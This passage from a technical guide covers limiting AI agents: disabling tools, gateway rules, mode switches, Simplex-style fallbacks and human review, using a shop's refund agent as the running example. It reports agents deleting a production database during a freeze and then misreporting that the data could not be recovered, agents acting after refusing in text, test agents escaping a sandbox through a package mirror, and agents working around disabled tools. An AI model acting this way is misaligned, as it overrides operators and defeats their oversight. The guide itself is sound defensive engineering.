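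Gemini and Grok models needed a different setup. Czapla gave them an invented conversation in which the assistant had already used the unlisted tool successfully, then asked for another call. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast all attempted it. Disabling a tool can create similar conversations. If the shop takes the refund tool off the list while customers are chatting, some conversations will already contain a real, successful refund when the customer asks for another.

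The fix is a few lines of ordinary code that check the tool name in each call against the current list of tools before anything runs. Czapla argues that model providers should run this check themselves, and that developers should include it in their own code until providers do.

### Removal or masking

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, advises against removing a tool partway through a conversation, based on work on Manus, a general-purpose agent. Earlier messages still refer to the missing tool, which often leads the model to make malformed or invented calls. Providers also cache the processed form of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning are faster and cheaper. Tool definitions usually sit near the beginning, so removing one forces the provider to process everything after it again.

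Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* confirms that changing a tool definition invalidates the entire cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, reading cached text costs 0.1 times the normal input price, and writing it to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times that price. The next request after a change therefore costs 12.5 times as much for any text that must be cached again. At the $3 per million tokens that Ji quotes for Claude Sonnet, a support conversation of 20,000 tokens would cost 7.5 cents to process again instead of 0.6 cents. If the shop has 70 conversations open, removing the refund tool would add a one-time cost of about $5.

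That is less than a tenth of an average refund, so it is no reason to delay in an emergency. The advice makes more sense for software that changes its tools at every step. A typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls. With a 100,000-token context, reading the cache 50 times costs $1.50, while rewriting it 50 times costs $18.75.

The stale references are harder to deal with. Some newer Claude models check that the conversation history is unchanged, so if the shop deletes the earlier refund calls, its request can return an error, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic also has a beta feature, described on its support site, that adds or removes tools during a conversation without editing the earlier turns.

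Manus keeps every tool definition in the prompt and disables a tool by *masking*. A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, choosing each token according to a set of probabilities. Masking rules out the tokens that would lead to a forbidden tool, so the model cannot write that tool's name. Manus gives related tools a common prefix, such as `browser_` or `shell_`, so its software can permit or block a whole group. Because the prompt stays the same, the cache remains valid and earlier messages still refer to defined tools.

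Providers now offer versions of this with different side effects:

- OpenAI's allowed-tools setting restricts calls to a subset while the full list stays in the request, and OpenAI recommends it for preserving the savings from caching.
- Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* accepts a list of allowed function names. In the mode its reference describes for this list, the model must always call a function, which doesn't suit a support agent that needs to tell a customer refunds are unavailable.
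- With Anthropic's models, changing the general tool-choice setting discards the cached messages but keeps the cached tool definitions and instructions.

Masking may also save less money than expected. In *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using GPT-5.6 reports that switching the tool-choice setting from "required" to "none" for the last step lost the whole cached prefix. This setting is separate from the allowed-tools list, but a team that relies on masking to save money should check its bill.

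Masking can also divert the model to another tool. OpenAI's models normally generate calls under a constraint that permits only listed tools. When Czapla gave GPT-5.2 the invented conversation, the model could not write the missing tool's name, so it called the web reader with an empty address. In another run, it fetched the same example page nine times, until it reached its call limit. Uppala saw a similar effect when filtering removed the forbidden tools. Llama was free to decline, but it still called another tool on 71% of the requests it could not satisfy. For the shop, an unnecessary order lookup would be harmless, but an unnecessary email to a customer might not be.

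Constraining generation can also be slow. In Czapla's tests of Anthropic's strict mode in early 2026, the first request with a single tool took an extra half minute while the provider compiled the constraint, and every change to the tools caused the delay again. With 15 tools, compilation took a minute and each response took twice as long.

### Refusing the call

Removing or masking a tool reduces the number of attempts to call it, and a check on each call blocks the attempts that remain. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, explains that hiding a tool cannot replace the check. The software that runs the agent assembles the tool list, so an agent that builds its own list or contacts the tool server directly can still try to call a hidden tool. Baran's company, Cerbos, sells software for such checks, but Czapla's demonstration supports the same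 conclusion. Hiding the tool is still useful alongside the check, because a model that isn't shown the refund tool won't plan to use it or waste turns retrying it.

Some gateways do both with one rule. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway's tool list omits any tool that the rules would always refuse. A tool that the rules allow in at least some circumstances stays on the list, and the gateway decides each call separately. A rule against all refunds would therefore hide the shop's refund tool, while a rule against refunds above $50 would leave it visible. The rules cover only tools, so the gateway always lets through prompts and data files that a tool server offers.

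Revoking the credential takes effect at the payment service and doesn't depend on the gateway. It stops any program that presents the revoked token, including one that bypasses the gateway. It also stops legitimate users of the token, so if the website and the support agent share one, revoking it could halt checkout payments. The shop avoids this by giving the agent its own token in advance.

Revocation takes effect immediately only if the system checks for it before each action. Many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. In Lee and Lee's test system for controlling data sharing between companies, revoking an agreement stopped the next action only when the system checked the revocation list for every decision. The system permitted 99 more requests after revocation when it cached decisions for five seconds, and 591 when it cached them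 for 30 seconds.

The payment service can also refuse refunds, for example through a setting in the shop's account. This block is the most complete, because every refund has to go through the service, but it is also the least selective. Unless the service can distinguish the agent from the staff, it also blocks refunds by the people who handle amounts above $100, and they are the obvious replacement for the agent.

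For most tools, refusing calls at the gateway is probably the best first step, because it is precise and easy to reverse. If a refund tool, for example, still issues refunds after that, the operator can revoke the credential it uses.

### Switching off refunds at the shop

Suppose the bad prompt edit is live, the agent is requesting 60 refunds a minute, and an operator has decided to disable the refund tool. For simplicity, assume no cap is in force.

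To disable a single tool, the operator adds one rule at the gateway that forbids its use. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an example that forbids a single refund action on a single gateway. A forbidding rule overrides every rule that permits the action, so the operator doesn't need to find and edit existing permissions. The rule also sits outside the agent's code, so nobody has to redeploy the agent.

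AWS's guidance on toggles says changes propagate quickly but gives no figure for the gateway. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* says one run of its deployment command takes two to three minutes. In that time the agent would issue 120 to 180 more refunds, worth $7,200 to $10,800. An operator can also create the rule with a direct request to the service, which accepts the request before it activates the rule. The operator should therefore wait for confirmation that the rule is active and then send a test call that should fail.

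Preparing the rule in advance also saves time during an incident, because a rule for one tool must contain the identifier of that tool's gateway, which the operator would otherwise have to look up. Sample code in AWS's *Policy integration* includes an emergency rule that blocks all refunds. Alternatively, the agent's software can read an on/off setting from a configuration service every few seconds. AWS suggests this for finer control inside the agent, but it works only if the agent's software acts on the setting.

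AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that adding or changing a rule that depends on a session's history, such as a running total, invalidates active sessions, so their next request fails with an error. To disable the tool without disrupting every open chat, the shop should use a rule that ignores session history.

When the model next requests a refund, the gateway returns an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with the text "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". The model continues from there, but the message doesn't indicate whether the block is permanent, whether to try again, or what to tell the customer. Other gateways handle blocked calls differently. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for model requests, has a *Tool Permission Guardrail* that can either block or rewrite. Blocking makes the whole request fail with a server error, which breaks the chat unless the shop's software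 handles it. With rewriting, the customer receives a reply written without the tool.

The rule doesn't stop calls that the gateway has already forwarded, because the gateway checks each call only once, before forwarding it. If the payment service takes two seconds per refund, about two refunds will have passed the gateway when the rule takes effect, and the shop will lose about another $120. The loss could be larger if the gateway reused its decisions. If it stored each permission for 30 seconds, the agent could issue about 30 more refunds, worth $1,800.

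A delay before payment creates a much larger backlog. If each refund is held for two hours, a fault that lasts 40 minutes leaves 2,400 refunds in the queue. The new rule does not affect any of them because they passed the gateway before the change. The operator has to pause the queue as well, or the shop will pay out $144,000 after disabling the tool.

The change can also take effect partway through one customer's request. The faulty agent tries to refund eight or nine orders per conversation, and the gateway checks each call separately, so it may approve three and refuse five. The shop needs a record of the completed refunds from the payment service, not from the agent's summary.

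A model that receives an error may try again. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists aggressive retries of permanently failed tools as a common mistake and recommends a separate retry policy for each tool. Repeated calls to a disabled tool move no money, but they slow the chat and fill the logs. The shop can prevent most of them by having its software add a sentence to the error saying that the tool is off and retrying will not help.

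Duplicate payments are the more expensive problem. If the operator revokes the credential during a refund and the connection drops before the payment service responds, the shop doesn't know whether the customer has the money. If its software saves the call and resends it when the tool is back, or a member of staff issues the refund by hand, the customer may receive $120 for a $60 kettle. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with each refund so that the payment service can recognise and ignore repeats. Staff refunds need the same key, for example one based on the order number. Anyone retrying an uncertain refund should first look it up at the payment service.

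An agent can delegate work to other agents, which may have their own tools and credentials. Suppose the support agent passes complaints about damaged goods to a second agent that contacts the payment service directly. The new rule doesn't stop the second agent, because its calls never reach the gateway. Even if the second agent uses a gateway, it may be a different one, and AWS's example rule covers only the gateway it names. Uppala states explicitly that the filtering proxy cannot prevent this.

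Baran cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that software should check authorization at each step of a chain of agents and again at the system that carries out the action. The shop therefore needs to keep a list of every program that can issue a refund and the credential each one uses. If the list is out of date, the operator can stop the remaining refunds at the payment service, but this also stops staff refunds.

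AWS lists not telling users that a feature is disabled as a common mistake, since it leaves them unsure what the agent can do. But a model left to explain the problem may invent a reason. In an example from LiteLLM's documentation, the gateway blocks a weather tool and rewrites the response. The user reads that the model has no real-time internet access, when the actual reason is the gateway's rule. A shop's agent whose refund tool is disabled might tell a customer with a cracked kettle that the order doesn't qualify for a refund, and the customer might believe it.

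The shop can avoid this by having its software replace the bare error with a message such as "Automatic refunds are paused. Your request is saved, and a member of staff will reply by tomorrow." The shop must then save the request and have someone reply by that time. Sending the message straight to the customer is safer than asking the model to pass it on, because the model could add a promise the shop hasn't made.

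### When another tool can do the same job

The refund tool is easy to disable because it has only one function. Other tools can do almost anything, such as a *shell*, which runs any command on a computer, or a browser tool, which can click any button on a website. Suppose the shop had also given its support agent a browser to track parcels on couriers' websites. If that browser is logged in to the payment service, the agent can open the order there and press the refund button. The gateway receives a call to click a point on a page, so a rule that forbids the refund tool doesn't match it.

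An agent can work around a disabled tool without any hostile purpose. If a customer wants a refund and the tool returns an error, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Disabling a dedicated "delete volume" tool would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, because the agent sent its command directly to the hosting company.

The shop could try to inspect the general tool's actions, for instance by refusing shell commands that contain the payment service's address. This catches the simplest attempts, but a command can also run a script that the agent wrote earlier or assemble the address from pieces, and no list of forbidden text covers every variation. With a browser, the gateway would have to determine what a click at a given position will do.

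Limiting what the general tool can reach is a stronger control. The shop can keep payment credentials off the machine that runs the shell or browser and block that machine's network access to the payment service. Baran recommends such network restrictions alongside any gateway.

Even with network restrictions, agents can reach a forbidden result through a service they are permitted to use. Lee and Lee recount an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were working in a test environment that had no direct internet access but let them use a mirror, a server that supplies software packages. The agents used the mirror to communicate with one another, then combined previously unknown security flaws with publicly exposed credentials to reach the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The test ran without OpenAI's usual production safeguards, which OpenAI's report found can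 reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. A support agent is also far less likely than an agent in such a test to attack a server.

Lee and Lee acknowledge that their design doesn't address this threat. A system that judges each action separately can approve every step of a plan whose result it would have refused, and they expect a determined planner to sometimes get such a plan through. As a mild example, if the shop's email tool can write to the accounts department, the agent can ask a colleague there to issue the refund, and the colleague may comply.

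The operator should disable a capability, not just the tool named after it. To disable refunds, the operator should check whether any of the agent's other tools could move money with their current credentials and network access. If the browser could, and nobody can quickly log it out or block the payment site, the operator should switch off the browser too. The support agent then loses parcel tracking but can still look up orders and answer questions.

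A coding agent reads files, runs tests and deploys software largely through its shell, so disabling the shell leaves it able to do little except reply with text. The operator can disable a single capability only if that capability depends on a credential or network connection that the operator can remove separately.

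## Bypassing the model by state or by class of case

Disabling the refund tool stops every automatic refund, including those the agent would have handled correctly. The online shop can often lose less by bypassing the model only at certain times or for certain requests. Software decides when to bypass it using a *predicate*, a yes-or-no question about facts the software can look up or estimate.

A state predicate checks a condition of the system, such as whether the payment service is down, whether a change freeze (a period in which nobody may alter live systems) is in force, or whether the order data is out of date. At any given moment, the condition is either true for every customer or false for every customer. While it is true, a state bypass keeps requests from reaching the model.

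A class predicate tests a property of a single request, such as whether the refund is above $100 or whether the customer threatens legal action. Two customers who write in the same second can get different results, and neither result depends on whether the payment service is working. Case routing sends matching requests to fixed rules or to a person.

The shop should keep bypasses by state separate from bypasses by class because they fail differently. A bypass by state is temporary, so the main risk is that it starts late or that nobody ends it. When a bypass applies to a class of requests, it has no set end, and the main risk is that software misclassifies a request. Suppose the payment service fails and an operator responds by lowering the human-review limit from $100 to $0. The 300 requests a day that the agent normally handles now go to staff, who can't pay refunds through a broken service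 either. After the outage, someone has to remember the old limit. With a separate outage state, the operator could have left the limit unchanged.

### A freeze that existed only in words

Software outside the model has to check both kinds of condition, state and class of case, and act on the result. A database deletion in July 2025 shows why. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze". According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

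The freeze was text in a conversation that no other software acted on, so the agent could write to the database throughout. The application also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. He tried another freeze on 20 July. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he posted that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and seconds later the agent broke this one too.

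The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. The agent said it had deleted the data because it "panicked" when queries returned empty results. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations afterwards in the same way as any other text.

An enforced freeze would be a setting that the database or a gateway checks before every write. Lemkin would have switched it on once, and the delete command would have returned an error however the model had processed the warnings.

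A model's own refusal, like a user's warning, does not reliably stop the model from acting. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models tools for reading files and running code. One task asked for the deletion of a patient's record "just for fun". Several agents, including one running GPT-4o, refused in text, then read the patient file anyway and tried to run code that would remove the record. The test used old models and only four tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often current models do this. But software that relied on the written refusal would not have blocked the attempted deletion.

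The same problem arises with classes of case. If the shop's prompt tells the agent to hand over legal threats, a bad prompt edit can remove that instruction along with the others. A separate classifier avoids this. It may be a language model too, but it has its own prompt and no tools, and ordinary software acts on its answer.

Replit responded by separating the databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that the aim was "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and has access to a read-only copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database reach the production database only when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them after the user approves.

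This limit applies whether or not anyone has declared a freeze, so it protects live data better than a freeze would. But it doesn't keep the agent from changing code when the user wants it to stop. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan, but SaaStr doubted that mode would enforce a freeze.

The separation has gaps as well. If a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the column's data. The separation also probably doesn't protect an outside database that the user has connected to the application. Under the old system, copying an application copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

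### Building a mode switch

A *mode switch* is a small state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named modes and changes mode only on conditions its operators have listed. For each state, the shop needs two modes, normal and bypass. Its operators write down when the bypass begins, what happens during it and when it ends.

| State | Enter the bypass when | During the bypass | Leave when |
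|---|---|---|---|
| Stale order data | The data is more than 60 seconds old | A web form saves refund requests, and no refund goes out | The data has stayed under 20 seconds old for 5 minutes |
| Payment service down | 5 of the last 20 refund calls failed | The same form | 20 test calls in a row succeed |
| Change freeze | A manager switches it on | The gateway refuses every change to live systems | A manager switches it off |

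Stale data matters because the gateway checks a copy of the order database before it allows a refund. If the copy falls ten minutes behind, an order refunded five minutes ago still looks unrefunded, and the agent can refund it again without breaking a rule.

The gap between 60 and 20 seconds prevents *flapping*, or rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the age of the data, measured once a minute, is 55, 62, 58, 63, 57 and 61 seconds. If 60 seconds were the threshold for both entry and exit, the switch would change mode five times in five minutes, and one customer might meet the agent, then the form, then the agent again. With the gap, the switch enters the bypass once and stays there. Engineers call this use of separate thresholds *hysteresis*. *Introducing recovery thresholds for metric alerts* (Windzberg, 2017) describes the same remedy for monitoring alerts that keep firing because a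 measurement hovers around its threshold. The drawback is that refunds stay paused for a while after the data has become usable.

A fixed gap treats the first failure of the day like the tenth. Internet routers have used a method that takes repetition into account. In the version that RIPE, a forum of network operators, documents, a router adds a fixed penalty each time a route disappears. It stops using the route when the penalty passes a cutoff, and the penalty then halves at regular intervals until it falls below a lower reuse threshold. The wait after the last failure is:

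wait = half-life × log₂(penalty ÷ reuse threshold)

With a half-life of 15 minutes and a reuse threshold of 750 points, a penalty of 1,500 means a 15-minute wait, and a penalty of 6,000 means a 45-minute wait. The shop could apply the same formula to a payment service that keeps recovering and failing.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a switch *latched* if it holds until a separate release condition is met, and *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the original problem clears. All three rows of the table describe latched switches. A person has to release the change freeze because no measurement can establish that the reason for it has passed.

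The payment row needs test calls because once the bypass stops refunds, there are no refund calls to count, and the failure count stays where it was. A test call should do something harmless, such as looking up an old payment.

The shop also has to choose what the switch does when the age of the data is unknown. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Under its requirements, it must not take over if a subsystem that supports it has failed, because a mistaken manoeuvre could kill the pilot. The shop's switch should instead enter the bypass, because a mistaken bypass only delays some refunds.

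Unnecessary bypasses still do harm if they lead people to disconnect the switch. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation of Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. The shop can reduce this risk by dry-running a new mode switch for a few weeks and counting how often it would have fired.

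The software should check the mode before it sends a request to the model, and the gateway should check it again before each call. The bypass can begin while the model is still writing, and without the second check, a conversation that started in normal mode would still complete a refund.

Operators need a manual switch too. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, combines one with a guard that lets the AI component run only within predefined conditions. CSIRO warns that frequent switching can hurt performance in near-real-time systems. Staff also have to know which mode the system is in. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) lists confusion about modes among the reasons human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. If the shop's staff believe the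 agent is issuing refunds as usual, nobody will work through the saved forms.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of switching from a complex component to a simple one comes from control engineering. Lui Sha described it in 2001 as the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one before the system becomes unsafe.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they cannot verify a faster one. They run the fast program inside a small verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the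 slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

Software often can't check whether a steering command is correct, so for physical systems Sha proposes checking only whether the command might take the system outside the region in which the simple controller can keep it stable. If it might, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system carries it out, even if a better command existed. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

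Simplex has worked in practice. Auto GCAS uses this design, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and his jet went into a dive. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, 2025) reports that the fallback prevented faults on a pendulum and a small rover run by learned controllers.

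The shop can use the Simplex design for requests that involve money. The model is the complex controller, the gateway decides which controller handles each request, and the simple controller saves the request and pays nothing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex does not require the simple controller to match the complex one's functions, so the shop can use one that pays nothing and is therefore easy to verify.

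The analogy fails for the conversation itself. If a customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, no verified program can write the answer. The shop can fall back on a fixed message saying that a person will reply, but waiting is unsafe if the kettle is sparking. The gateway also has no equivalent of the 777's stability range, because it can add up refunds but can't measure how close a reply is to misleading someone.

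Applications to language models reflect this difficulty. Yu and colleagues call adapting such safety designs to language-model agents an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice to industrial plants, adopts the separation between model and judge but disclaims Simplex's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts agents' proposed infrastructure changes through a gate whose procedure is enforced by software, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. *GURU* (2026) stays closer to Simplex because it automates engineering work, where a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm can serve as the verified component.

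Some decisions stay uncertain however good the gate is. The gateway cannot see whether a kettle is really cracked. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for cases like this. In the shop's terms:

chance of paying a false claim ≥ chance of paying an honest claim − δ

δ measures how well the available evidence separates honest claims from false ones, from 0 if the evidence looks identical to 1 if it never overlaps. Suppose the shop wants to pay 90% of honest claims. If it has only the customer's word, and liars write exactly as honest customers do, it will also pay at least 90% of false claims. If photographs raise δ to 0.6, it will still pay at least 30% of them. No rule, model or person can do better with the same evidence, so the shop has to collect more evidence or cap the loss.

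### Exact classes and estimated classes

For some classes, software can determine exactly whether a case belongs. Refund amount, destination country and the number of earlier refunds on the account are all fields in the shop's records, which the gateway already reads.

An exact field can still measure the wrong thing. The shop sends refunds above $100 to a person, but a customer who bought two $90 lamps in one order can ask for two separate refunds, each below the limit. The shop would do better to define the class by the total for the order.

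A legal threat is not a field in any record. The shop needs a *classifier*, a program that estimates from the text whether a request belongs to the class. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose 50 of the day's 10,000 conversations contain a legal threat, and the classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On an average day it produces these results:

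| | Legal threat | No legal threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 47.5 | 199 |
| Left with the agent | 2.5 | 9,751 |

Staff receive about 247 conversations, and only 19% of them contain a threat. The classifier catches nearly all the threats and wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary conversations, but ordinary conversations are so numerous that the false alarms outnumber the threats. For half the routed cases to contain a threat, the shop would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.5% without losing recall, and a stricter threshold usually loses some.

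Whether it is acceptable for only 19% of routed cases to be real threats depends on the costs. If each false alarm takes $4 of staff time, false alarms cost about $800 a day, or $17 for each threat caught. That's cheap if an automated reply to a legal threat could weaken the shop's position in a dispute. With only 5 threats a day and the same error rates, the cost rises to about $168 for each threat caught, and only 2% of routed cases are real. The shop should estimate how common a class is before it pays for a classifier. The calculation doesn't account for whether reviewers can keep up and judge well.

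A second classifier can reduce false alarms by checking only the flagged conversations. If it keeps 95% of the real threats and rejects 90% of the false alarms, staff receive about 65 conversations a day, of which 69% are real threats. The number of missed threats rises from 2.5 to about 5 a day. These figures are probably optimistic, because conversations that the first classifier misclassified are likely to be hard for the second one too.

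The shop could also use a list of words such as "lawyer" and "sue". The list gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, but it misses "my solicitor will be in touch" and flags every customer named Sue.

Classifiers become riskier when the gateway uses them to approve actions instead of routing requests. Suppose a classifier judges whether a proposed refund is justified and wrongly approves 5% of bad ones. An agent that receives a refusal can reword its justification and try again. Wan and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through:

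1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This gives 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If the classifier made the same mistake every time, retrying would not help. Real classifiers probably fall in between.

Wan and colleagues solve the problem by having the gate fix the set of permitted actions before the model proposes anything. For the shop, the gateway would use only the shop's own records to list which of the customer's orders can be refunded and the maximum amount for each. The agent could choose only from this list, and rewording a request would not add to it. The chance of a forbidden refund is then at most the chance that the list contains a mistake, even if an attacker controls the model. This holds only if the model has no other way to issue a refund.

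### Apple's suspended news summaries

In January 2025 Apple switched off a language model for one class of content. The model condensed several iPhone notifications into a short summary. Willison (2024) reported in December that it had turned a BBC headline into the false statement that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. It had also turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

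About a month later, Apple disabled the summaries for every app in its News & Entertainment category (Brome, 2025, *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*). The change first appeared in a test version of iOS 18.3. Summaries for other kinds of apps, such as messaging, kept working.

Apple defined the class by the app's category rather than the notification's content, so the phone could check an exact field and needed no second model to recognise news. But the category matched news only roughly. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* names Plex and YouTube, apparently among the apps that lost their summaries, though most of their notifications are not news. A headline that arrived by email or in a chat would presumably still have gone to the model. This was probably the right trade-off for an urgent suspension. Including too many apps did little harm because users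 still received the original notifications.

The suspension lasted about six months. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple restored the feature in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025 and said it had improved the summaries. Users could choose summaries separately for each category, and the phone showed news summaries in italics with a label. According to AppleInsider, news was the only category with a warning. In it, Apple told users that summaries might change the meaning of headlines and that they should verify the information.

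The feature then stayed in the public release, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms. Italics and warnings do not make a summary more accurate, and readers still have to check it themselves. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* questioned whether the new summaries were better than the old ones.

### The argument for fixed rules

If a class of case is easy to recognise, a company can often let fixed rules handle it from start to finish. Engineers who favour this make three claims, each true only within limits: fixed rules are predictable, testers can therefore check them fully, and a company should use them wherever they apply.

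Fixed rules are useful because they are predictable. A customer can't talk a rule into an exception, and retrying a refused call with the same facts gives the same refusal. But a rule can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but a programmer counts from the order date. If 15 of the 500 daily refund requests come within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after the order, the rule wrongly refuses all 15. A model that misreads the policy 1% of the time makes 5 mistakes a day. The rule's error is easier to fix once someone finds it, because a programmer can reproduce it and correct every future case with one change.

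Copies of the same rule share the same errors. *GURU* cites the nuclear industry's experience that software faults common to every identical copy are the main concern when several safety systems fail together. The usual defence is to build the copies differently. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, summarises Sha's view that reliability depends less on how varied the components are than on whether one simple, dependable core protects the critical functions. Sha's advice is more practical for the shop, which can more easily write and thoroughly test one short refund rule than three independent versions.

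Rules need to be short to be testable. A tester can try all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no conditions, but twenty conditions have more than a million. Kroll and Berzins argue that it is hard to generalise about the behaviour of rule engines, programs that draw conclusions by combining many stored facts and rules, because nobody writes down directly how such a system should behave in each situation. A large rule system can be as hard to predict as a model, even though it always gives the same answer to the same input.

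Rules can take over only some of the model's work. A rule can refund an order that the customer cancelled before it shipped, because the shop's records contain every relevant fact, but it can't decide what to offer someone whose wedding gift arrived a week late. The shop could add rules for late gifts, then for gifts that were late because of a wrong address, and so on, but each exception makes the whole set harder to test. This tradeoff is the strongest reason to keep a model for unusual requests.

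Rules also go out of date while continuing to run normally. For example, *BGP route flap dampening*, a page in a routing program's manual, still documents the command for penalizing unstable internet routes but adds that its use is "not recommended nowadays". This is a reason to give each rule an owner and a review date, but not a reason to prefer models, since prompts can go out of date too.

*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of work at the company Imprint, describes moving a task from a model to code. Colleagues posted links to proposed code changes in a chat channel for review, and the engineer wanted software to mark the messages whose changes no longer needed it. A prompt instructed a model to read the last ten messages, extract each link, look up the status of the change, and mark the message if the change was merged or closed.

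The feature mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked unmerged changes as merged, and colleagues then ignored them. These false marks could leave a change without a reviewer, which is worse than the few seconds a reader loses when a mark is missing. People stopped being able to trust the marks, so the feature did not solve the original problem.

The engineer's team then let an ordinary script run a workflow instead of the model. The script has the same tools and can call a model, but a model controls only the steps that the script hands to it. Every step in this task has an exact answer, so a model could contribute little. The engineer reports that the approach has worked very well for complex workflows but gives no error rates.

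The team still starts every workflow with a model and moves it to code only if the model proves too unreliable or too slow. A coding model usually writes the script in one attempt, and engineers review it like other code, so people can read and test it for mistakes before it runs. Starting with a model suits a task where an early error means a missed review. For refunds, the shop should probably start with rules for the simple classes and give the model the rest, since otherwise it would discover the model's errors only after they had lost it money.

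The scripts at Imprint have the same permissions as the model they replace, so moving a task to code doesn't reduce the blast radius. If the shop replaced the agent with a refund script, the script would need the same hourly cap.

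## Sending cases to human review

A person has to review any case that the online shop doesn't trust to fixed rules or the model, as already happens with its 200 daily refunds above $100. Whether this review limits the damage depends on when the person checks the agent's work.

In *approval before an action*, the gateway holds one proposed tool call, such as a $60 refund, until a person allows or refuses it. In *case review*, a person takes over the whole request, reads the conversation, decides the outcome and answers the customer. In *later checking*, a person examines refunds the agent has already paid.

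Human approval limits damage because the agent can spend money only as fast as people approve. Four reviewers who spend six minutes on each refund approve at most 40 an hour, or $4,000 at the $100 ceiling. If each of them clicks "approve" every five seconds, they let through 48 refunds a minute, close to the 60 a minute that the faulty agent issued when nobody was checking. So this limit holds only while reviewers read each request. The gateway must also run exactly the call that the reviewer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one that runs.

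Case review limits damage more tightly in the cases it covers, because the model takes no action in them, but it does not limit damage in the cases the agent still handles.

Checking refunds after they are issued can't limit the damage from the first errors, but it shortens the time to stop a fault and can recover money while the refunds are still reversible. Checking 5% of the 300 automatic refunds means 15 cases and 1.5 hours of work a day. If three of the 300 are wrong, reviewers will find one about once a week. A fault that affects every refund would appear in the first few cases sampled, provided someone reviews them the same hour rather than the next morning.

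### When a referral is worth its cost

A referral costs staff time, and a wrong decision by the model costs money. Chow's rule, from 1970, weighs one against the other:

refer the case if p < 1 − d

Here p is the probability that the model's preferred answer is right, and d is the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a six-minute review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $60. Leaving the case with the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $60, so a referral is cheaper when 1 − p is above d, which is 4/60, or about 0.067. The shop should therefore refer refunds where p is below 93.3%.

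The rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. However, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

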